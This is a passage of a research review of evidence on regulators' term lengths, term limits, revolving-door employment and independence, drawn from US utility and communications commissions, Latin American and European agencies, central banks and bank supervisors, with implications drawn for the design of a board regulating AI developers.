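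Law and Long also looked at 129 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, and found enough information on 97 of them. On average they had served 6.6 years, and 36% went into the private sector. Commissioners who were legally barred from working on their past cases had served about 3.2 years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small, and the barred group may have been only about 11 people, since the only ban of this kind in the paper's summary statistics covered 11% of the sample.

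Legal term length did not significantly predict how long these commissioners served. Each extra year in the legal term was associated with about 0.6 more years in office, but the margin of error easily included zero. Most of the terms were similar in length, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies like Leaver's, which use the legal term as a proxy for how long commissioners expect to stay.

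Hauge and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure. Commissioners left mid-term at a 39% higher rate in states that restricted how soon they could work for regulated companies. They inferred that most departures were political, because restrictions should have reduced departures if commissioners were leaving for industry rewards. But a ban on working on past cases covers more work with every case a commissioner decides, which gives anyone planning a career in industry a reason to leave sooner. That would also raise the departure rate, so the finding fits either explanation.

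### Industry jobs as a reward for expertise

Barring regulators from later industry jobs could also make them worse at their work. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant made versions of this argument in separate papers in 1995. Companies value former regulators more if they understand the industry, so the prospect of a job gives regulators a reason to learn about it while in office. In Che's model, companies cannot observe a regulator's ability directly, but an able regulator can demonstrate it by supervising them aggressively. A ban on later jobs weakens these incentives and may discourage ambitious people from joining. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that it may also cost the government more, since regulators may accept lower pay if they expect a career in industry afterwards.

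In Leaver's model, less able regulators are softer on utilities when they care what future employers think, because those employers hear only the utility's complaints. But an employer that has dealt with a regulator for years can judge for itself, and may be more impressed by toughness than friendliness. Officials who expect to sell their expertise in complicated rules also have a reason to write complicated rules.

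Studies of regulators' careers give mixed evidence on whether those who move to industry are more lenient beforehand. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites research in which tougher communications and financial regulators were more likely to move to industry, and research in which insurance commissioners were lenient before they moved.

Emery and Faccio studied 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. After a company hired someone who had left a federal agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87% higher than before. They attribute this mainly to the recruits' fresh knowledge or contacts. They found no such rise when the recruit had been out of the agency for more than two years. But half of those later recruits had been gone for at least 14 years, so the finding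 does not show that a two-year cooling-off period would be enough.

The knowledge also cost the government money. After hiring former officials, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases they obtained were 24% larger. These effects were concentrated in simpler contracts, so complexity is unlikely to explain them. Procurement differs from regulation, but a former AI regulator could bring a developer the same kind of inside knowledge.

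### What federal officials give up to keep their options open

Federal pay records are rare evidence of how much officials value a later job while they are still in government. Officials whose salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) are barred from contacting their former agency about its business for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries cluster just below the threshold.

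The clustering was significant in 33 agencies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of personnel in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was exempt until 2013, and its staff's salaries began to cluster only in 2014. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary.

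The SEC's rule change also provides evidence that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more lenient, contrary to Che's prediction that it makes them tougher. Once the restriction applied, attorneys paid above the threshold had less to gain from industry, and they stepped up enforcement. However, the officials who held their pay down had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues. This supports Che's concern about talent, since agencies that restrict later jobs may lose some of their best people.

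Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a model to these results and simulated other policies. Extending the restriction from one year to two reduced leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, partly because officials could still avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold. Doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials cut leniency by 50% but also cut the supply of staff by 4.1%. A cooling-off rule for an AI board could avoid the threshold problem by covering every member regardless of pay. The simulation suggests that checking members' decisions while they are in office would reduce leniency far more than lengthening such a rule.

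### Shorter service and more departures

Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, traced the careers of 755 commissioners who served on 17 federal commissions between 1887 and 2000. In their first job after leaving, 12% worked for a company their commission regulated, 19% for a law or consulting firm, and 7% for a lobbying firm. Commissioners who had served longer were more likely to join a regulated company or a law or consulting firm. The predicted chance of doing so was 49% higher after 34 years of service than after one.

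Katic's result fits Tirole's account as well as it fits Che's view of why companies hire regulators. Katic treats years of service as a measure of expertise, which would support Che's view, but commissioners who serve longer also have more time to build relationships with the industry.

Shorter service also means more departures, so a board can send more members to regulated companies or to law or consulting firms even if each member is less likely to take such a job. If members of a five-seat board served six years on average, about the same as in Katic's data, 20 would leave over 24 years. At the average rate of 31%, about six of them would take one of these jobs. If members served 12 years instead, only ten would leave. Their chance of taking such a job might rise to about 40%, if Katic's 49% means percentage points and the increase is spread evenly over the years, so about four would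 take one.

Katic also counted how many remaining commissioners each departing one had served with for more than a year. Those who left more such colleagues behind were more likely to join law and consulting firms, which may value the contacts. The result is fragile, since it was not significant when Katic counted colleagues who had overlapped for at least 30 days, 90 days or three years. If it holds, staggered terms have a drawback. Each member who departs from a staggered five-member board leaves behind up to four colleagues whom a new employer might want to reach, whereas nobody has a former colleague still in office when a whole board leaves together.

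### Montana's eight-year cap

In Hauge and colleagues' data, only Arizona, Montana and New Mexico had term limits that affected utility commissioners, and the limits could have influenced at most ten decisions about reappointment or re-election. That is too few to estimate how term limits affect prices or leniency. Montana is still a useful example of how a term limit works.

Montana's voters elect five commissioners by district to staggered four-year terms. A 1995 bill, the Montana Legislature's *Providing Term Limits for the Members of the Public Service Commission*, introduced a cap on their service. People cannot run if, by the end of the current term, they will have served eight or more years in a 16-year period, according to the current text in FindLaw's *Montana Title 69. Public Utilities and Carriers § 69-1-105. Term of office*. One commissioner, first elected in 2018, reached the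 limit in 2026, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *Background on Term Limits in Montana*.

Commissioners cannot get around the cap by resigning early, because the law counts the whole term. But the law appears to let some people serve more than eight years. A person who fills the last three years of a vacant term and then wins a full term will have served seven years, which is below the limit, and could run for another four-year term. The cap also allows former commissioners to return after enough time away, so a utility might still have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

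The commission has long struggled to attract experts, so the cap cannot be the only cause. In 1974, two decades before the cap, the political scientist James Lopach wrote that commissioners had, with very few exceptions, arrived "without impressive credentials". He blamed the elections, in which name recognition counted for more than training. Nowakowski found that at least 16 of the 24 commissioners elected between 1990 and 2011 had been state legislators.

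MTPR's *Lawmakers consider proposal to appoint rather than elect utility regulators* (2026) describes a bipartisan plan to appoint Montana's utility commissioners instead of electing them, which would let the state set professional requirements. The Montana Chamber of Commerce and a few industry groups supported it because they wanted more energy expertise on the commission. Brad Molnar, a sitting commissioner, objected that voters should have a say in who serves.

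A 2025 bill in the Montana Legislature would have had commissioners appointed to six-year terms, with a cap of 12 years in any 24. A later draft, the Legislature's *Generally Revising the Selection of Members of the Public Service Commission* (2026), would let the governor remove a commissioner only for incompetence, malfeasance or neglect of duty. It would generally require at least ten years of relevant professional experience and, before appointment, three years of separation from any company that the commission regulates. The separation rule would not cover jobs after a commissioner leaves. If these requirements were combined with an eight-year cap, the state would have to find at least five qualified newcomers every eight years, none of whom had recently worked for the companies where much of the expertise is.

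## Communications regulators in the United States, Latin America and Europe

Studies of utility commissions mostly use prices and rate reviews to infer how commissioners treat companies. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecommunications, researchers can compare each member's votes with their earlier and later jobs. The FCC also has five seats, staggered five-year terms and no limit on reappointment, which makes it similar to the kind of board people often have in mind for AI.

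### Five seats and one expiry a year

The Communications Act, as published by govinfo, lets a commissioner whose five-year term has ended stay until a successor takes the oath, but not beyond the end of the next session of Congress. No more than three of the five commissioners can belong to the same party. The president normally appoints or reappoints one commissioner each year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commission* (1988).

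Commissioners of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to serve seven-year terms. A 1986 law, available on govinfo, cut the terms to five years. To keep one term expiring each year, it gave one seat a single four-year term and another a single two-year term. The shorter terms strengthened presidents by raising the share of seats a president could expect to fill in four years from four-sevenths to four-fifths.

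### Votes and industry jobs

In 1979 the political scientist William Gormley compared the votes of seven FCC commissioners between 1974 and 1976 with their industry backgrounds. He used split votes because members don't differ in unanimous ones. According to Emery and Faccio's summary of his results, decisions favouring broadcasters were more likely when people from broadcasting joined the commission.

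Seven people are too few to separate the effect of a commissioner's background from that of party or personal conviction. A president who wants lenient regulation may pick former broadcasters because they already believe in it. Rules about terms would also do little about this kind of influence, because the member is sympathetic to the industry before taking office. Requiring appointees to have spent some years away from the industry, as Montana's 2026 draft bill does, addresses it more directly.

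Jeffrey Cohen extended the analysis in 1986 by following commissioners from entry to exit. Later writers have summarised his results in conflicting ways. Emery and Faccio read them as showing that an industry background did not explain how commissioners voted, and that those whom the industry later hired had been less supportive of it than their colleagues. That would fit Che's argument that companies want regulators who have shown their ability by being tough. It would not rule out commissioners becoming friendlier to the industry near the end of their terms, because one who opposes it for four years and supports it in the fifth still has an unsupportive record overall.

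With a fixed term, everyone knows in advance when a regulator's last year will be. A 2021 draft of Emery and Faccio's study provides some evidence that foreseeable departures matter. It covers US executive agencies, where senior officials can expect to lose their posts when a new president arrives. Companies generally hired from an agency when it was issuing unusually many fines. But when the hire came just after a presidential election, the company had previously received unusually few fines and unusually many contracts from the agency.

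Emery and Faccio call this evidence circumstantial. The draft also found that companies renegotiated their contracts less often after hiring former officials, but the later version found the opposite, so the draft's other results need some caution. If the election pattern is real, it adds to the worry about non-renewable terms.

Katic found more direct signs of favourable treatment at the US Department of Agriculture, which approves genetically modified seeds. Between 1995 and 2010, companies that would later hire a regulator got better results from the department while that person still worked there, but not after the person joined the company. Katic infers that the companies gained from the regulator's influence in office rather than from the expertise they later hired. Companies with worse regulatory records were more likely to form such ties. These regulators were department officials,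 though, not board members who vote in public and serve fixed terms.

Some FCC commissioners have drawn a lot of criticism for the jobs they took after leaving. Downie (2011), in *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless*, wrote about Meredith Attwell Baker, who announced that she was leaving the commission to become chief lobbyist for Comcast and NBCUniversal after voting to approve their merger. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, looked at seven former commissioners and found that they had gone on to company boards and senior advisory jobs.

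Such cases show that companies value former commissioners, but they can't show that the prospect of a job changed a vote. A commissioner who sincerely thinks most mergers are harmless would have approved this one anyway and would also make a convincing lobbyist for the merged company.

Voting records may not show all of an industry's influence, because a commission votes only on matters put before it. A company may gain more when the commission never takes up a subject than when a vote goes its way. Pawel Popiel analysed 7,530 speeches and statements that FCC commissioners made between 1994 and 2017. According to a NewsLab summary, both industry ties and party affected which topics commissioners raised.

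### How party limits lengthen vacancies

Staggered terms require the president and the Senate to fill or renew a seat almost every year, and they are often slow to do so. In *Appointment Delay for Vacancies on the Federal Communications Commission*, Nixon (2001) found that the legal limit on members from one party significantly lengthened FCC vacancies, but divided government, in which the president's opponents control the Senate, did not.

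A likely reason is that the limit sometimes forces a president to nominate somebody from the other party, which neither the president nor the president's allies are eager to do quickly. The limit stops a president from filling every seat with members of one party, but it also leaves the commission short of members more often.

Nixon's example from the early 1950s shows how much one seat can matter. In September 1952 Robert Jones, a Republican commissioner, announced his retirement. President Truman gave the seat temporarily to Eugene Merrill, a Democrat, but the Senate never acted on Merrill's nomination. After taking office, Eisenhower chose John Doerfer, a Republican, whom the Senate confirmed in April 1953. A prompt vote on Merrill would have left Eisenhower facing four Democrats, two Republicans and an independent. Doerfer's confirmation instead gave each party three members.

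While Merrill held the seat, he played a deciding role in the merger of ABC and Paramount, which Nixon thinks was perhaps the commission's most important case of the decade. Doerfer, who got the seat because of a few months' delay in the Senate, later became chairman and told Congress that rigged television quiz shows broke no law and did not call for an FCC investigation. He resigned in 1960 in a scandal over his dealings with Storer Broadcasting, which had a case before the commission in 1953.

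Members who stay on after their terms expire can fill some of these gaps temporarily. Jessica Rosenworcel left the FCC in January 2017 when her holdover period ended, and returned in August after the Senate confirmed her for another term. In 2026 the commission had only three members. A company needs to win over two people for a majority on a board of three, compared with three on the full commission of five. Long vacancies can therefore undo some of the protection that a larger board provides.

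### Written and actual independence in Latin America

A new president may remove a regulator after one year even if the law sets a five-year term. In *The degree of commitment to regulator independence*, Montoya and Trillas therefore combined data on legal independence with measures of independence in practice, including how often governments replaced the people in charge. They studied telecommunications regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1990 and 2004.

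Suppose the law sets a five-year term but four people hold the post in eight years. They serve two years each on average, less than half the legal term. A purely legal index would give this country the same score as a neighbour where every regulator served all five years, while a combined index would rank the neighbour higher.

Early replacement is an imperfect sign of political interference. Regulators also leave for better-paid jobs, and one who does whatever the president asks may stay a long time. If a new government dismisses a regulator whom the industry had captured, a measure based on turnover will record a loss of independence, even though the public may be better off.

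Montoya and Trillas found that independent regulators were associated with better performance in the telecommunications sector, and that purely legal indices of independence appeared to underestimate the benefit. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries*, Trillas and Montoya (2011) found that independence had a positive but "probably modest" effect on network penetration, the share of the population with a connection. They also argue that legal independence moves the problem of commitment without solving it, because a government that might break a promise about telephone prices might also break its promise to leave the regulator alone.

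Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A government that investors distrust has the most to gain from an independent regulator, so countries with poor networks may be more likely to create strong regulators. In that case, a simple comparison would make independence look less useful than it is. Trillas and Montoya (2013), in *Independent regulators*, tried to correct for this and again found a modest, statistically significant effect on network penetration. They described the statistical tools for the correction as far from perfect.

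These results concern politicians more than industry. A telephone company spends heavily on cables and masts that it cannot move elsewhere. Once it has built them, a government can win votes by forcing prices down, as the elected politicians did in Schram and Ule's experiment. Companies have more reason to build if politicians cannot easily replace the regulator, because they have less reason to fear forced price cuts.

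A captured regulator could reassure investors at least as well as an independent one by letting companies charge high prices. Customers would then get more connections but overpay for them. Capture could also slow a network's growth, for instance if the regulator kept new competitors out to protect an established company. Network growth is therefore not evidence of whether a regulator resisted the industry. The findings also apply poorly to frontier AI developers, because few people want an AI regulator in order to persuade those companies to invest more.

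### Mexico's abolished regulator

Fixed terms do not protect regulators whose agency is abolished. Mexico's constitution gave the commissioners of the Federal Telecommunications Institute staggered nine-year terms and barred them from serving again, which is stronger protection than FCC members have. A later constitutional reform eliminated the institute along with other autonomous agencies.

Its successor, the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, began work in October 2025 with five commissioners instead of seven, according to Access Partnership's *Telecommunications in Mexico* (2025). The commission sits inside a government agency for digital transformation and telecommunications, although the law grants it technical and operational independence. The first version of the bill would have given that agency all the regulatory powers. The separate commission was one of 107 changes made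 after public discussions of the bill.

Under the new arrangement, Mexico's state-owned electricity company will also compete directly in telecommunications services, so the government will own one of the companies in the market while one of its agencies houses the regulator. Political control of the regulator could therefore amount to favouritism towards that company.

Long terms may make abolishing a regulator more tempting. If seven seats have evenly staggered nine-year terms, a new president needs about four to five years to appoint a majority. Mexican presidents serve only six years, so a president with enough votes to change the constitution can get a different regulator much sooner by replacing the whole body. An AI board created by ordinary statute would be even easier to abolish.

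### Tenure and industry ties in Europe

European governments have mostly let regulators finish their terms. Thatcher (2002), in *Regulation after delegation*, studied the careers of people who ran competition, utility, media and financial agencies in Britain, France, Germany and Italy between 1990 and 2001. He found no formal dismissals. Resignations were rare and often for personal or professional reasons, such as an attractive job elsewhere. The table shows how many regulators had party or business ties and how many left early. The totals differ because he could not trace everyone's career and some were still in office.

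| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly tied to a political party | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
| Resigned before the term ended | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |
| Came from the private sector | 22 of 31 | 5 of 19 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 40 |
| Went to the private sector afterwards | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 16 |

Early resignation rates were similarly low in all four countries, at 13 to 17%, but business ties varied widely. In Britain, where no regulator had a public link to a political party, most came from private companies, and nearly all of those who left went back to the private sector. Regulators can therefore be secure from politicians and still be close to business. The numbers are small, though, and private-sector jobs were not always in the regulated industry. On the Continent they were often consulting jobs, sometimes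 part-time and taken after retirement age.

It is harder to tell whether Britain's regulators were also more lenient. Thatcher reads court cases as a sign that companies have not captured a regulator. Companies seldom brought them in Britain, where the regulators in the sample faced 27 in total over the whole period. In Germany, companies challenged about 80% of the telecommunications and postal regulator's decisions, which led to roughly 2,000 cases in about four years.

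Merger decisions support the opposite conclusion. Britain's competition commission blocked or set conditions on 56 of the 108 mergers it investigated in detail, compared with 21 of 132 in Germany. But ministers decided which British mergers the commission could investigate, and they sent it fewer than 5% of those that qualified. If the commission received only the worst cases, its high rate of intervention is weak evidence that it was tough.

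Thatcher also found that senior members of the competition authorities served for long periods, averaging from 5.3 years in Italy to 7.7 in Germany. He counts this as a sign of independence from politicians, and notes that regulators on average stayed much longer than ministers, and even longer than governments. In Tirole's account of hidden favours, however, long service also gives an official and a company more time to build a relationship. An index that adds points for long tenure may therefore be a fair measure of the risk of political influence but misleading about the risk of capture by companies.

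### Agency heads with ties to the opposition

Thatcher's figures show that politicians held back, but they don't show whether the law was the reason. In December 2006 Portugal's socialist government limited the next year's rise in electricity network charges to 6%, although the independent energy regulator had proposed up to 16%. The regulator's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest. The government dismissed him immediately, which kept him from appearing before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it replaced him with an economist who had served in earlier socialist governments.

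Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* followed about 300 chief executives of 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries from 2000 to 2013. About a third had ties to a party, such as having stood for election or advised a minister. The study compared how long they stayed in office with an index of the legal rules for their post, which covers who appoints the head, the length of the term, whether the head can serve again, the grounds for dismissal and whether the head can hold other offices.

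One year after appointment, at agencies with legal rules of average strength, heads with ties to an opposition party left at 3.8 times the rate of heads without party ties. The ratio was 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and after about four and a half years there was no significant difference at any agency. The gap was smaller where the rules were stronger. At agencies that scored about ten points above the average on the index, opposition ties did not significantly raise the risk of leaving, even in the first year. Ties to the governing party made no clear difference.

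This is good evidence that legal protection restrains politicians when they have a motive to remove a regulator's head. However, the groups are small, and by the third year the significant effect applied to only 15 heads with opposition ties. The study also counts every departure as a removal unless it was due to death, illness, promotion, or an age or term limit, so it does not distinguish a head who leaves for a job in industry from one whom a minister forces out.

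Overall, agency heads protected by stronger rules were more likely to leave in about the first three years, and less likely to leave only after six and a half. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that highly independent agencies may attract more political and media attention early on, but the data do not establish whether this is the reason. Because the index combines term length, reappointment and dismissal in a single score, it cannot show which rule matters, or whether a legislature should lengthen terms or tighten the grounds for dismissal.

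Strong rules also did not keep parties out of the selection. Party ties were more common among heads of highly independent agencies (38%) than among heads of the least independent ones (29%), though the difference was not statistically significant. A government can therefore appoint an ally whom the next government will find hard to remove, and an ally of the industry would also be hard to remove.

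Earlier studies differ on how much the law affects regulators' independence in practice. Ennser-Jedenastik cites work by Maggetti on 16 regulators, which found only a weak link between legal and actual independence. A larger study by Hanretty and Koop of 87 agencies found that heads with stronger legal protection were less likely to lose their posts when the government changed.

### Boards without a second term

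Few regulators bar their members from a second term. *Comparing regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2009) surveyed 175 regulators in 88 countries and seven fields, including competition, energy and telecommunications. The most common arrangement for board members was a five-year term, renewable more than once. Only 9 of 132 boards ruled out reappointment, while 52 allowed it once and 71 more than once. One-term limits were somewhat more common for agency heads, applying to 22 of 162.

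Half of the boards allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and a quarter allowed it for any reason. A typical member could be denied a second term over an unpopular decision but not dismissed for it, so reappointment was often the easier way for a government to apply pressure. The survey's questions on terms covered length, renewal and dismissal but not staggering, so it cannot show how common staggered boards are.

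Some boards gave industry a formal role in choosing members. Of the 102 boards with a nomination stage, unelected bodies other than the agency itself nominated the candidates for 17, and Hanretty and Koop explain that these bodies were mainly the regulated industries. Where industry nominates members, a limit on tenure would achieve little, because industry would also nominate the replacement.

European Union law requires some security of tenure but does not ban reappointment. Under the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, heads or board members of national telecommunications regulators must serve terms of at least three years, and governments can dismiss them only if they no longer meet conditions set in national law before their appointment. For electricity regulators, EU law prescribes terms of five to seven years, renewable once, and calls for rotation of members. A government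 could comply with the telecommunications rule by appointing regulators for three years and renewing their terms whenever it likes their decisions, which would not reduce their desire for reappointment.

The seven members of France's communications regulator, Arcep, serve six-year terms and cannot be reappointed. Apart from the chair, a third of them leave every two years. The French president appoints three members, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint two each. The French president therefore cannot appoint a majority, even if every seat falls vacant at once. Staggering alone could not guarantee this.

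Only one of the six former French regulators whose next job Thatcher recorded went to the private sector. This is weak evidence against the fear that a ban on second terms drives members into industry, because the group is small and includes regulators from several agencies. France is also unusual in that many of its regulators come from the *grands corps*, elite branches of the civil service to which they can return when their term ends. Members of an AI board who came from companies or universities would have no such guarantee, so the same ban might send more of them to the developers they had regulated.

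## Central banks and bank supervisors

Few communications or energy regulators bar their members from a second term, but two of the world's most powerful central banks do. Terms at both banks are also longer than the six years France gives its communications regulators. Central banks set interest rates, and many also supervise commercial banks. Governments tend to want low interest rates before an election, while banks want lighter supervision. Most research on central bankers' terms concerns pressure from governments, but several studies of bank supervision are relevant to pressure from banks.

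### Fourteen-year and eight-year terms

The Federal Reserve Board supervises US banks and helps set interest rates. Under the Federal Reserve Act, its seven members serve fourteen-year terms, and no more than one term can expire in any two-year period. The president can remove a member only for cause, and Trump v. Cook has brought the meaning of "for cause" before the Supreme Court. Someone who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, but someone who finishes a predecessor's term can then be appointed to a full one. A member could therefore serve for almost 28 years, though most leave far earlier.

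Each term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty. If a seat takes three years to fill, the new member serves eleven years instead of fourteen, and the term still ends on schedule. Members whose terms have ended stay indefinitely until a successor takes over, so they can serve an informal second term despite the ban on reappointment.

The chair and the two vice chairs serve four-year terms in those posts, and the Act sets no limit on renewals. Since 2010 one of the vice chairs has overseen bank supervision. This official has a secure seat on the board for up to fourteen years, but needs the president's support every four years to keep the job that matters most to banks. A long term on the board does not remove the wish for reappointment if the board's most important post has a short, renewable term.

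The Act also bars members from working for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System until two years after they leave, unless they serve their full term. This exception gives members a reason to stay, but it also lets the longest-serving members, who have had the most time to build the relationships that Tirole worried about, go straight to a bank.

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), the six members of the ECB's executive board each serve a single eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. It can do so only at the request of the ECB's own governing bodies, so national governments cannot start the process. Governments would also find it hard to abolish the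 board the way Mexico abolished its telecommunications regulator, because the rules are part of the EU treaties.

The statute does not require staggered terms. According to the encyclopedia article *Executive Board of the European Central Bank*, the first members received terms of different lengths so that one would leave each year. But a member who replaces someone who left early gets a new eight-year term, not the rest of the old one. Each early departure therefore shifts the schedule, and several terms could eventually end close together, which the Federal Reserve's rule prevents.

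The executive board also has only a minority of the votes on interest rates. The rest belong to the heads of the national central banks, up to 15 of whom can vote at a time. The statute guarantees these governors terms of at least five years but does not stop their governments from reappointing them. As many as 15 of the 21 votes may therefore belong to governors who hope for another term.

### How often governments replace governors

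Long terms protect central bankers only if governments respect those terms. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared law with practice in up to 72 countries. It scored each central bank's legal independence from 0 to 1 and counted how often the bank changed governor between 1950 and 1989. The turnover rate is the number of changes divided by the number of years, so a rate of 0.25 means that governors lasted four years on average.

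| Country | Legal independence, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | Average time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.03 | 29 years |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.13 | 8 years |
| Spain | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5 years |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | 13 months |

Argentina's central bank was legally more independent than Spain's. Argentina's governor had a four-year legal term but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Across all the countries, the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

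Cukierman and colleagues suspected that a central bank's independence suffers badly once it changes governors more than 0.2 to 0.25 times a year. Most countries hold elections at least four years apart, so above that rate a governor tends to leave before the government does, and each government can choose its own governor. Below that rate, turnover is a much weaker guide to independence. Iceland did not change its governor in the 1980s, yet inflation averaged more than 30% a year.

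Turnover among central bank governors appeared to predict inflation in developing countries but not in industrial ones, while the reverse was true of scores for legal independence. But Sturm and de Haan later found, in *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), that the link between turnover and inflation was often not significant after they controlled for other influences. Where it was significant, the result depended on including countries with very high inflation.

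Inflation may also cause turnover, because governments dismiss governors who fail to control prices. With Axel Dreher, the same two economists tested this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job* (2007), using data on governors in 137 countries. They found that higher inflation, elections and political instability all made a governor more likely to be replaced, and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. In *When is a central bank governor replaced* (2010), they studied governors who left before their legal terms ended, and again found that political instability made replacement more likely.

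A more direct approach is to find out why each governor left. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, read news reports about 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They judged 50 of the changes (38%) to be politically motivated, because the government had either pushed out the old governor or chosen the new one for political reasons. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors replaced in the political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

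After a government announced a political change of central bank governor, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. This is consistent with governments replacing governors to get cheaper credit. Countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence did not have noticeably fewer political changes of governor.

These studies provide very little evidence about influence by banks. They test whether governments can get interest rates that suit their own needs, and a governor who was too friendly to banks could still serve a full term and keep inflation low.

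### Stronger protection and more political appointments

A government that cannot easily dismiss a governor has more reason to choose a loyal one. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates each new governor's independence from the government using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists.

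Central banks' legal independence grew greatly over the period, but the new governors were no more independent. In countries where the central bank controlled monetary policy, political appointments became more common after reforms meant to protect governors from politicians. Ioannidou and colleagues think governments may have appointed their own people to undo the reforms. The pattern was weaker where outsiders were watching, such as when a country was applying to join the EU or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

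Ennser-Jedenastik likewise found that party ties were somewhat more common among the heads of the most independent European agencies. Dividing appointments among three authorities, as at Arcep, or requiring a large majority of governments to agree, as at the ECB, would do more to prevent political appointments than a longer term.

Political appointments may also bring in more people from business. In Bolhuis and colleagues' data, 12 of the 50 governors who took office in political changes had worked mainly in the private sector, compared with 4 of the 82 others. They cite work by Prachi Mishra and Ariell Reshef that links governors' experience in finance to greater financial deregulation. The numbers are small and the private sector includes more than banks, but the data suggest that a rule that makes politicians focus on appointments could give companies a reason to focus on them too.

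### Independent supervisors and bad loans

Bank supervisors check whether banks are lending carefully and hold enough capital to absorb losses. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2025) conducted the largest study of whether independence helps them, *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability*. They built an index of supervisors' legal independence in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. It covers how the head of the agency is appointed and removed, the length of the head's term, the agency's separation from government, its power to make technical rules and politicians' role in its budget. They compared the index with the share of each bank's loans that were non-performing, meaning borrowers had fallen far behind on payments.

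*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports that a one-unit increase in the index was associated, on average, with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in this share. How much that matters depends on how far a realistic reform would move the index. The link held for large and small banks, with and without political connections, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. The study found no such link when it used an index of central bank independence instead, which is another reason not to treat studies of interest rates as evidence about supervision.

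An earlier version of the study, from 2020, looked at reforms instead of the level of the index and covered more than 3,000 banks in about 40 countries. The share of bad loans was 2.8 percentage points lower in the year after a reform that made supervisors more independent. This is a large drop for a single year, since careless loans usually take longer to go bad. Many of the reforms came in 2011 and 2012, probably in response to the financial crisis, so some of the drop may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. The estimate also rests on only about 50 reforms, although it uses around 35,000 yearly observations of banks.

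Banks have less reason to lobby politicians for lenient treatment when their supervisor is independent. But Fraccaroli and colleagues point out that banks can still lobby an independent supervisor directly or offer its staff jobs, and their index does not measure either. The index also combines the head's term with rules on budgets and technical standards, so it cannot show whether longer terms would reduce bad loans.

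Legal independence can also be a misleading guide to how independent an individual supervisor is in practice. The 2020 version contrasts Germany's supervisor, which is formally under the finance ministry, with Turkey's, which has strong legal independence. The IMF found no evidence that the German ministry influenced supervisory decisions, but it saw several ways the Turkish government might influence them.

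Splitting bank supervision between two agencies might make capture harder, because a bank would have to win over both. Fraccaroli (2020) compared 116 countries between 1970 and 2016 and found fewer bad loans where the central bank and another agency shared supervision. The link was statistically significant only in countries with high corruption, which is where a second supervisor should help most if it works by making capture harder.

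### Federal and state supervisors taking turns

In the United States, a state agency and a federal one (either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)) take turns examining many state-chartered banks, with examinations usually 12 or 18 months apart. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can open branches or merge.

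*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this arrangement to compare the two supervisors between 1996 and 2010. Such comparisons are usually biased because banks can choose their charter and may pick a supervisor that suits them. Here the supervisors alternated on a fixed schedule, so on average both saw the same banks in the same condition.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors had more bank failures.

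This is strong evidence that supervisors can apply identical rules very differently, but it is not evidence that familiarity makes them lenient. Agarwal and colleagues compare two agencies that had different budgets and loyalties and that both repeatedly examined the same banks. They do not compare examiners who had known a bank for one year with those who had known it for ten.

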